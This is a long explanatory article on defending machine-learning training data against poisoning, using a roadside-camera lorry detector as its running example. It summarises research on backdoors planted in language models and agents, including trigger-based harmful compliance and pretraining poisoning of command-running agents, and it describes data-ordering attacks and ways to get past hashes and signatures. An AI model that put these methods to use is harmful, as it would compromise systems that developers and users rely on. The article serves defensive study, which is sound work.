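# Securing the data pipeline for machine learning against poisoned samples

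## How poisoned samples reach a training set, and what integrity checks can show

To train a machine-learning model, engineers collect a dataset of examples, such as images, sentences or sensor readings, and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the dataset. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds samples to the dataset or alters existing ones so that the trained model misbehaves in a way they chose. The attacker does not need access to the training program or the finished model.

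Some poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in a sentence or a certain sticker on a vehicle. The model works normally on other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat poisoning as an attack on integrity, the part of information security concerned with keeping data authentic and uncorrupted, which they think government and industry have neglected. Poisoning can be harder to deal with than tampering in ordinary software, they explain, because a scanner can flag a malicious edit to a program's code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves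 that if an attacker installs a backdoor purely through the labels of poisoned data, a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. But the defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Few defenders have these at the start, which is a good reason to check the data before training.

Which checks are useful depends on whether an attacker altered an existing sample or contributed a new one. If the attacker altered something that an honest person recorded, such as the pixels of a stored photograph, comparing it with the original exposes the change. A contributed sample, here called an injected sample, has no honest original to compare with, and the file in the dataset is exactly the one the attacker meant to send.

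### One image from a roadside camera

Suppose a county highways department wants a model to spot lorries on a road closed to them. A camera photographs a lorry there, and the photograph goes through many steps before any model learns from it.

A person at the roadside can interfere before the camera takes a photograph, by sticking a pattern on the lorry or holding a printed picture in front of the lens. The camera will then record what is there. Inside the camera, a sensor turns light into numbers and a small processor compresses them into a file. The manufacturer's programmers, a maintenance contractor or a thief who can reach the camera could change the software so that it edits photographs or sends out ones the camera never took.

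The file then travels over a mobile network to the department's server. If the connection is unencrypted, anyone who controls a link along the way can alter the file. A stranger with the camera's password can bypass the camera and upload pictures from a laptop. In storage, the photograph sits among two million others, and an administrator, or someone with an administrator's stolen password, can overwrite it or add new ones. The department has also bought 40,000 snow scenes from a vendor because its own cameras recorded little snow, and it knows only what the vendor told it about those pictures. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as supply-chain attacks on AI coding agents.

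Next, a worker at a labelling firm draws a box round the lorry and types "lorry". The worker could poison the sample without changing a pixel by typing "car" instead, and a firm that supplies pictures as well as labels could slip in extra pictures. A filtering program then removes blurred shots and near-duplicates. Whoever writes it has little chance to add a picture, but can decide which clean ones to remove and which suspect ones to keep. A resizing script shrinks the photograph from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 640 by 360. Anyone who can edit that script, or the free image library it relies on, can change every picture that passes through or add new ones. Finally, the training program shuffles the samples and feeds them to the model in batches of, say, 64. An insider on the training machine could swap or add samples in memory, or show the model some of them far more often than others.

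Only some of these people have to break into anything. The labeller and the vendor use access the department gave them, and the person with the sticker needs no access.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing one pixel of an image flips roughly half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash; trying files at random would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. So if the department hashes the lorry photograph on arrival and again just before training, and the hashes match, the bytes are the same. The check cannot detect changes made before the first hash. It also depends on keeping the recorded hash out of an intruder's reach, since someone who can replace both the file and its hash will pass the check.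 For millions of files, a Merkle tree combines all the hashes into a single value, and a manifest lists them with signed facts about the files' origin.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The camera holds a secret key, and its software combines that key with the photograph's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, but an intruder without the secret key cannot sign a replacement. A valid signature shows that some holder of the secret key approved these exact bytes. If a thief has copied the key, the thief's pictures will also pass the check. If the camera signs files after its own software has handled them, corrupted software can alter a picture and still get a valid signature for it, which is why there is interest in signing inside the sensor itself.

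Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it. For example, it might show that camera 114 took a picture at 7:42, worker 22 labelled it, and version 3.1 of a script resized it. Signatures make this record hard to forge later, but they don't ensure that the entries were true when first written.

Resizing a photograph changes its bytes, so the small version has a new hash and the camera's signature no longer matches, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The department needs evidence that the right script produced the small file from the signed large one. One source is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates running code from the owner of the machine. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed report that identifies the code it loaded, usually by hash. If the report also includes the hashes of the input and output files, an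 outside checker can connect the two photographs, provided the checker trusts the chip maker and the isolation holds. The attestation shows that the department ran version 3.1 of the script, but not that version 3.1 is free of bugs.

### Four questions about one sample

A hash can show whether the photograph has changed since some earlier moment, and a signature can show who supplied it. Signed provenance records and attestation can show how software processed it. None of these tools can show whether the photograph is true, or at least harmless.

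A signature check takes a file, a signature and a public key, and returns yes or no. It does not compare the file with the scene in front of the camera. If the camera signs one photograph of a lorry and another of a life-size cardboard lorry, both signatures are valid, so the check returns yes for both. To reject the cardboard one, a person or another program would have to judge the content of the picture, and that judgement has its own error rate.

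A bribed labeller can poison a dataset without failing these integrity checks. Suppose 300 photographs show lorries with a green triangle on the door, and the worker labels every one "car". The camera's signatures are valid, the worker signs the labels with a genuine key, the hashes match all the way to the training machine, and the attestation shows the approved resizing script. The model may still learn to classify lorries with a green triangle as cars. If an intruder in the storage system had instead changed the same 300 labels after the worker signed them, the signature check would have caught every change.

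The department could run a poison detector inside a trusted execution environment and attest to the result. This would prove that the detector ran on those files and passed them, but not that the detector was right. Knowing the supplier helps somewhat more, since a department may reasonably trust its own cameras over an anonymous upload. However, that trust is based on reputation, and a worker who takes a bribe can keep a good reputation until someone discovers it.

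Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences slightly differently, into infrastructure security and data auditing. Infrastructure security covers access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. Data auditing combines records of origin with filters that look for poisoned content. It seems better to treat the records and filters separately, because the records can be backed by cryptographic proof, while filters can only estimate whether a sample is benign.

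### How few samples an attack needs

How much the fourth question matters depends on how many poisoned samples an attacker must get into the training set. Researchers used to express this number as a share of the dataset. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues let their attacker control 0.1% of the training text. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger datasets are harder to poison because the attacker must supply more samples.

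In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption. The project was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on some 260 billion tokens, over twenty times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

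The backdoor was deliberately simple and low-stakes. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when each token of a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible damage. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training in models of all four sizes. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. Anthropic's published training curves show almost no effect on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models until they have trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the effect climbs steeply.

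Souly and colleagues found that success also depended on the number of poisoned samples in other settings. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. The number of poisoned samples used in training predicted success at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. However, the attack required more poisoned samples when many were packed into one batch. The researchers suspect that it requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

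To poison 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The study's attack needed 250, and it would need about the same number if the developer doubled the clean text. Random inspection becomes less likely to find the poison as the dataset grows. In the largest training set, only about one token in 620,000 was poisoned, so if all documents were equally long, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Almost anyone can write such documents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, because language models learn from public internet text. Anthropic adds, however, that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting material into the dataset at all, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion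 of one web page could make that page longer.

The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest models, and used only easy backdoors in pretraining, the first, bulk stage of training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. According to an appendix, the pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

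Two follow-ups from 2026 tested harder behaviours. One of them, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned a model that operates software tools to take a hidden extra action on a trigger. Its 161 runs varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set, but the attack needed more of them. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

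In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of models that they later turned into command-running agents. The backdoor survived a clean post-training stage. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and with the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and on 92.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number in the earlier study, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and because every training set was the same size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining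 data as part of an agent's security.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are easier to attack. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the number of poisoned examples needed for a reliable backdoor fell from 23 at 1.5 billion parameters to 15 or fewer at 7 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), where the poison pushed models towards a favoured answer, larger models lost more of the effect during post-training. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern. One kind of backdoor worked at 12 billion but failed at both 7 and 70 billion. On balance, 250 poisoned samples seems to be the number needed for one easy backdoor, and the rule that the number of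 poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data seems more reliable than the specific figure of 250.

Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, 500 of which carried a white corner patch and the false label 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as sevens. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits of the same kinds as the poisoned ones, the rate rose to 60.5%. They attribute the increase to the contrast between patched and clean digits. When every digit of those kinds has both the patch and the wrong label, nothing in the data links the label to the patch in particular, and adding clean examples without the patch creates that link. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated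 clean data did not have this effect on its own.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why poisoning a small share of the training data can be effective. It derives how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. The required strength grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup> for a model with fixed internal features, but only as π<sup>−1/4</sup> for one that learns its features, as modern networks do. If the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong with fixed features and about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones. The derivation covers a single simplified neuron and concerns the share of poisoned samples rather than their number, so it is consistent with the near-constant count but does not prove it.

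Dilution still protects against cruder sabotage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much random corruption worsened language models' performance on clean text, and found that the damage grew as a power of the poisoning rate. Someone who wants to make a model generally worse therefore has to poison more samples as the dataset grows.

Most of these numbers come from a different kind of model than the highways department's. A closer case is *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on a detector that finds objects in camera images, where the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off above 0.9%. The paper reports only shares, so it doesn't show whether a fixed number of poisoned images would work as well in a larger training set. This matters a great deal to the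 department because 0.9% of its two million photographs is 18,000, while one bribed labeller could poison a few hundred alone.

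## Binding a training run to a fixed dataset

Before the highways department trains a model, it can check that the files on the training machine are the ones it approved. Weeks may pass between the approval and the training run, and the department will probably use the same photographs for several models. Meanwhile, anyone who can write to the storage system can change a label or swap a picture. The department can guard against this with a commitment, a short value calculated from the whole dataset that nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different one. It stores the commitment where intruders can't reach it, recalculates the value from the dataset before each run, and refuses to train if the two differ.

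Measuring the finished model's accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing dataset hashes. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles by sound from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. He then relabelled 48 lorry recordings, about a quarter of those in the training set, as cars and trained it again. Over three runs, the poisoned network classified an average of 95.7% of the lorries in the test set as cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Lorries made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Comparing hashes would have exposed even one changed label.

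### Flipping one label in a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree hashes the samples separately and combines the hashes in pairs, so someone can check one photograph without having all two million. If the department instead joined all its files end to end and hashed the result, checking one photograph would require every file.

For each sample in a set of four, the department hashes the sample's number, its label and the hash of its image file together, which gives the "leaves" L1 to L4. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get N12 and N34, and hashes those two together to get the root, R. Suppose an intruder changes the label of sample 3 from "lorry" to "car".

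| Value | What the department hashes | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1, "lorry", hash of photograph 1 | same |
| L2 | 2, "car", hash of photograph 2 | same |
| L3 | 3, "lorry", hash of photograph 3 | different |
| L4 | 4, "van", hash of photograph 4 | same |
| N12 | L1 and L2 | same |
| N34 | L3 and L4 | different |
| R | N12 and N34 | different |

The new label changes L3, which changes N34, which changes R. The training program compares the new root with the approved one and stops because they differ. In Dahme's version, the program makes this check before loading any data. If the department has kept the other values in the tree, it can follow the differences down from R to N34 to L3 and find the altered sample without inspecting the rest.

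The tree also allows short proofs of membership. To convince an auditor that photograph 3 is in the dataset with the label "lorry", the department sends that sample along with L4 and N12. The auditor calculates L3 from the sample, N34 from L3 and L4, and R from N12 and N34, and checks that R matches the approved root. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of samples the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 samples, so a proof for a dataset of one million samples takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes. A plain list of the million hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

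A careless design can let two different datasets share a root. Dahme's formula joins the sample's identifier, its label and its file hashes end to end. If identifiers and labels are numbers of varying length, sample 12 with label 3 and sample 1 with label 23 both begin with "123". Someone could turn one record into the other, changing the photograph's label without changing the leaf. To prevent this, the program can write the length of each field in front of it or give every field a fixed width.

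The department should also sign the number of samples together with the root. Some implementations handle an odd number of hashes by repeating the last one. A dataset of three samples A, B and C then has the same root as one of four samples A, B, C and C, so an intruder could make the model train twice on C without changing the root. The values inside the tree allow a similar trick. N12 is the hash of a 64-byte string made by joining two leaves, and someone could present that string as a sample, which makes a four-sample tree look like a two-sample one. Signing the number of samples rules out both tricks. Many designs also add different prefixes to leaves and inner values before hashing them.

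### Signed manifests for datasets

A root is useful only if the training machine can verify who approved it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) adapts a Microsoft system, built to authenticate news photographs and video, for machine learning. The resulting system, VAMP, gives every dataset, program and model a signed manifest.

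A dataset's creator hashes the data and labels, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it. A certificate from a recognised authority links the signing key to a name. The manifest can be stored inside the dataset file, beside it (as training.csv.man for training.csv) or in an online database. VAMP also records the manifest or its hash in a public ledger, which preserves the order of publication, so a signer cannot backdate a manifest by changing a computer's clock. Before training, the model's developer checks the signatures on the data and the training software and recalculates the hashes. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model that refers to the manifests of everything used to make it.

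For a small dataset, VAMP hashes the whole file at once. It can divide a larger one into chunks of equal length and hash each chunk, so that several processors can share the work. But training programs usually read data in batches of a fixed number of samples, and two batches of 64 lines of text, for example, may differ in length. VAMP therefore has another format that records where each batch starts and how long it is, so that the program can check a batch just before using it. However, developers often choose the batch size by experiment, and Stokes and colleagues note that each size they might try needs its own set of hashes. A Merkle tree with one leaf per sample avoids this problem because the program can check the samples in any grouping.

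Developers normally hold back some of their data to test the model. VAMP can link the training, validation and test sets to the dataset they came from, but the link is a signed statement by the publisher. It does not prove that the parts together make up the original or that no photograph appears in two of them. With a hash for every sample, a checker can at least search for exact duplicates. The paper presents a design and does not measure how much it slows training.

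The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has since put similar ideas into an open standard, best known for the signed records that some cameras now attach to photographs. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, a manifest contains statements about a file, called assertions, which software bundles into a claim and signs. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which cites the VAMP paper, explains how to create manifests for datasets. A dataset in one file needs one manifest. For a dataset that spans many files or arrives as a stream, a top-level manifest lists the address and hash of each piece. Text and binary datasets generally can't hold a manifest inside the file, so it is stored in a separate file.

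C2PA recommends separate records for the training, test and evaluation sets and warns that attackers can poison a model by tampering with how a developer divides the data. Suppose a few correctly labelled images of lorries with green triangles, the bribed labeller's trigger, have ended up in the test set. The model will probably misclassify them, which could expose the attack. An insider could hide the problem by moving those images into the training set. A single list of hashes for the whole collection would still match, since every file is present and unaltered, but separate lists for each set would no longer match.

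The guidance also sets a bad example by naming SHA-1 as the hash for one of the files in a sample model listing. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could have a harmless file approved and then deliver a poisoned one with the same hash. Nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

### Checking data as it loads

If the department checks its dataset on Monday and trains on Tuesday, an intruder could change the files overnight. It is safer to hash the data as it reaches the processor that will train on it. However, training mostly runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and some newer systems copy data straight from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the computer's main processor, where security software normally computes hashes.

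*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) does the hashing on the GPU. For models, it builds a Merkle tree, which suits a GPU because thousands of small processing units can hash different blocks at once. For datasets, it uses a lattice hash, which turns each sample's hash into a row of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535 and adds the rows position by position, wrapping around to 0 after 65,535. The order of the samples doesn't affect the total, so the training program can shuffle them as usual. After one pass through the data, Sentry compares the total with the one the supplier signed. If the data came from several suppliers, it keeps a running total for each.

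Gan and Ghodsi tested this on a workstation GPU with 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts. Loading, checking and preparing the data was up to 27 times as fast for images, and up to 10 times as fast for text, as in a version that ran the checks on the CPU. With batches of 32, the checks took 13% of the processing time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% in the CPU version. Raising the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 made the checks take 15% longer. For models, the fastest Merkle tree method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU.

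These speeds are encouraging, but the test images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. The highways department's two million photographs, at 640 by 360, contain about 9,000 times as much pixel data as all the test images combined.

Sentry also detects an altered sample only after a full pass, by which time the model has already trained on it. Many large language models see most of their training text only once, so for them Sentry would detect the change only at the end of the run. The department could instead keep all two million leaf hashes in memory, which would take 64 megabytes, and check each photograph as it arrives. The image hash that Gan and Ghodsi describe covers the pixels but not the label, so a flipped label would apparently leave the total unchanged unless the user added labels to the hashed data. Finally, an attacker may be able to alter many samples so that their hashes still add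 up to the signed total. Sentry's totals are 64 bytes long, whereas the standard form of this hash, which Facebook engineers published in 2019, uses 2,048 bytes to make finding such alterations impractical.

### Signatures that have to last

Governments have begun to recommend checks of this kind. The fullest advice is in *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2025. It sets out best practice, mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

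The agencies advise organisations to sign a dataset when they take it in, and to use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. If someone permanently resizes or crops an image, they should add the new version as a separate entry with a note of what changed. The agencies want these records kept in a signed database that allows additions but no silent edits. Each time a training run opens the database, the program should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, the agencies advise the organisation to abort the run and audit the whole database.

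They also recommend quantum-resistant signatures. The security of common signature methods, such as ECDSA and Ed25519, depends on a mathematical problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker with one could derive a secret key from the matching public key and sign anything in the victim's name, including a backdated manifest. Dahme uses the term "harvest now, forge later" for an attacker who collects signed manifests today and forges similar ones once such a computer exists.

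This hardly matters for a signature that someone checks once and discards, but training records may need to last much longer. If the department builds one model after another on the same photographs, it may want to know in 2041 what it approved in 2026. By then a forger might be able to produce a second 2026 manifest that lists poisoned photographs and has an equally valid signature. Dahme uses ML-DSA, a signature method that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, which relies on a different problem that no known quantum method solves efficiently. The Merkle tree doesn't need to change. The best known quantum search would cut the work of finding a file to match a given SHA-256 hash from about 2<sup>256</sup> steps to 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still far too many to carry out.

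Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference to their backdoor. This undermines the agencies' advice, published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers any poisoned samples if there are only a few.

### Clean data in a harmful order

Training on a dataset that matches its signed root can still produce a sabotaged model, because the order of the batches affects the outcome. The model's parameters change after each batch, so each batch acts on a model shaped by the earlier ones.

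A model with one parameter is enough to show this. Suppose the parameter, θ, starts at 0. Batch A has the gradient θ − 1, which pulls the parameter towards 1, and batch B has the gradient 2(θ + 1), which pulls it towards −1 with twice the strength. At each step, the training program subtracts a tenth of the gradient. If A goes first, the parameter moves to 0.1 and then to −0.12. If B goes first, it moves to −0.2 and then to −0.08. In general, with step size η, the result of training on A and then B is approximately

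θ − η(g<sub>A</sub> + g<sub>B</sub>) + η<sup>2</sup>H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub>

where g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>B</sub> are the gradients at the starting point and H<sub>B</sub> is the rate at which B's gradient changes as the parameters change. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term alone but turns the last one into η<sup>2</sup>H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub>. The last term is small for one pair of batches, but a training run contains a great many pairs.

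*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack. The attacker controls some component that delivers data to the training program, such as the disk, the operating system or the code that picks random samples, and does not need to see the model. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the same batches and uses it to estimate how difficult each sample is. After that, the attacker delivers the data in a chosen order, such as easiest to hardest.

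Changing only the order of the batches reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. A news article classifier lost very little accuracy. When the attacker also moved individual samples between batches, the image models did no better than guessing in almost every later training pass.

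The department would notice a collapse like that and start again. A backdoor is more worrying, and Shumailov and colleagues created one without any poisoned samples. Their attacker calculates how a batch of poisoned images would change the model's parameters, then tries random combinations of clean images until one would change them in nearly the same way, and sends that batch instead. On a CIFAR-10 model, the trigger worked 99% of the time with poisoned images. With clean images, it worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, although results varied widely between runs. Every clean image was genuine and correctly labeled, so neither a hash check nor a person inspecting them would have found anything wrong.

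The experiments used small models, and it is unclear how well the attack would work on a large language model. The remedy is fairly easy in any case. The department can generate the order of the samples from a random seed and record both the seed and the contents of every batch, so that a checker can recalculate the order and compare it with the record. Somebody outside the training team should supply the seed after the department has committed to the dataset. Otherwise an insider could try thousands of seeds and keep the most harmful one. C2PA's guidance also warns about tampering with the order of the data, but a signed list of batches cannot ensure that a training program follows it.

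### Proving which data a run used

Suppose a neighbouring county wants to use the department's lorry detector. The department can show it a signed root for the dataset, but the root does not prove that the training program used that dataset, or that it used no other data. The county needs evidence about the training run itself, which researchers have tried to provide in three main ways.

Repeating parts of a training run is the least compute-intensive way to check that it used a given dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. A checker then retrains some of the stretches between checkpoints and compares the results with the recorded ones. GPUs introduce small random differences, so the checker accepts any result that is close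 enough.

Repeating every stretch of training would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues add a quicker test. A model predicts a sample unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. For each stretch, the checker measures how much the model improved on the samples it supposedly saw and compares this with its improvement on samples it never saw. The checker finds the level of improvement that 10% of the unseen samples fall below. If only 2% of the supposedly seen samples fall below that level, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of them (2% divided by 10%). The developer must also use a starting point and data order fixed in advance. Otherwise, they could present the finished model as the random starting point and claim that hardly any training took place.

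Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But the checker sees all the data and the model, and must keep them secret. The methods also have no mathematical guarantee. Most importantly for poisoning, Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few samples. They wanted to catch developers who lie about a substantial part of their data. If someone slipped in 250 documents, which was enough to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the check would very probably miss them.

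Attested execution can cover every sample. The department runs the training program in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a report containing the hashes of the program, the dataset and the finished model. If the program checks each sample against the Merkle root and derives the order from the agreed seed, the report covers those steps too. The county does not need to see the photographs, but it has to trust the chip maker and the isolation, which researchers have sometimes broken. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs support trusted execution, so the method can in principle handle large models. Atlas, a research framework, combines such reports with C2PA records.

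There is little direct evidence on the overhead of binding a training run to a fixed dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trusted execution environment added 3–6% to the running time, but only the code that selects samples and prepares the training steps ran inside it. The main calculations ran outside.

Their main proposal uses zero-knowledge proofs, which remove the need to trust the hardware or the developer. The developer first publishes the hash of the starting model, a description of the training method and the Merkle root of the dataset. For every training step, the developer then proves that the samples belong to the committed dataset, that the agreed procedure selected them, and that the model update was correct within a stated rounding error. Each step must start from the model the previous step produced, so the developer cannot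 skip or reorder steps. Software then combines the proofs into one. The county would learn that the developer followed the rules, but nothing about the individual samples.

To limit the computation required, Akgül and colleagues cover only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. On a server with four large GPUs, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove in the smaller of their two main set-ups and 31.2 seconds in the larger. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps one at a time would take almost 47 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second. The approximations needed for the proofs made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2–3%.

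The fine-tuning study doesn't name its model or give the model's size, so its speeds are hard to judge. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters processed 512 tokens correctly takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU. A proof of a training step must also cover the calculation of the updates, and the fine-tuning study used sequences four times as long. Its times therefore seem plausible only for a much smaller model.

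Liang and colleagues consider proving the whole training of a large language model impractical because it takes too much computation. They list Kaizen among the earlier systems, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10.1 million parameters, so a thousand steps would take about ten days. In their own system, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. They estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of the separate parts of the calculation. But the proof has no connection to the training data, and a model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor's text happened to include the trigger.

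Other researchers have looked for a middle way. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model's individual answers to an authenticated fine-tuning dataset. 

For a lorry detector, the department probably doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. They are most useful when the data must stay secret and the two sides cannot agree on hardware to trust. If the county is allowed to see the photographs, it could repeat the entire run, since a lorry detector takes little compute to train compared with a large language model. Even then, a very small change to the dataset might fall within the margin that the checker allows for random differences between GPUs.

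### Poison already in the dataset

If a department calculates its Merkle root the day after a bribed labeller has finished adding 300 false labels, the root commits to those labels along with the rest of the dataset. Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the model was trained on exactly those labels. If an employee later corrected them, every training run would stop with a tampering warning until the department signed a new manifest.

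The commitment would still be useful in an investigation, because it establishes which samples the department approved. However, a commitment made shortly before training covers only the last few hours, and the department can't simply extend it back to when the photographs were taken, because resizing gives every photograph a new hash.

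## Securing preprocessing code and its outputs

Once the highways department's script has shrunk a photograph, the camera's signature no longer matches it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that merely recompressing a picture or converting it to another format invalidates its C2PA hash, even if the picture looks exactly the same. Tokenizing text causes the same problem because it turns sentences into lists of numbers.

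Having the camera sign a smaller version in advance doesn't solve this, because the size the department will need isn't known yet. This year's model may need pictures 640 pixels wide and next year's 960.

Under C2PA, the editing software signs the new version with its own key. Datta, Chen and Boneh object in *VerITAS* that anyone who relies on the picture must then trust the editing software and the safety of its key, and that open-source tools typically have no way to protect a key. The standard also allows looser matching, for instance by perceptual hash, which is meant to survive recompression. But an attacker may be able to craft a different picture with the same perceptual hash and attach a genuine photograph's history to it.

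### Recording a transformation

To link the small file to the signed original, the department needs a new record with at least four entries.

| Entry | For the lorry photograph | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input hash | Hash of the signed 1920 by 1080 file | Pass off a small picture that came from an unsigned photograph |
| Code hash | Hash of script version 3.1 and the libraries it uses | Run an altered script that edits certain pictures |
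| Settings | 640 by 360, resizing method, compression level | Pick a resizing method that is easier to exploit |
| Output hash | Hash of the 640 by 360 file | Replace the small file after resizing |

The code hash has to cover the libraries a preprocessing script loads as well as the script itself. A resizing script may use an image library to do the resizing, so someone who replaces the library can change every picture without changing the script's hash. It is safer to package the script with everything it loads and hash the whole package.

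Data files that the code relies on also belong in the record, such as a tokenizer's vocabulary file, which assigns a number to each token. Suppose an intruder swaps the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" while the tokenizer prepares the training text, then swaps them back. The model will learn from text in which the two words have changed places, even though the original text and the program are unchanged since the developer approved them.

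The script must also shrink the labeller's box by the same factor as the photograph. A misplaced box gives the sample a bad label even if the photograph is fine, so the output hash should also cover the box. If the script crops photographs at random, the record should include the random seed too.

For two million photographs, the department can make one record for the whole job and use a Merkle tree to cover the individual files. Each leaf should contain the hash of a large file and the hash of the small file made from it. With separate trees for inputs and outputs, a checker couldn't tell which small picture came from which large one, and 250 extra pictures might go unnoticed among the outputs.

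The record doesn't yet prove which script ran, because anyone who runs the resizing job can enter the approved script's hash and then use a different script.

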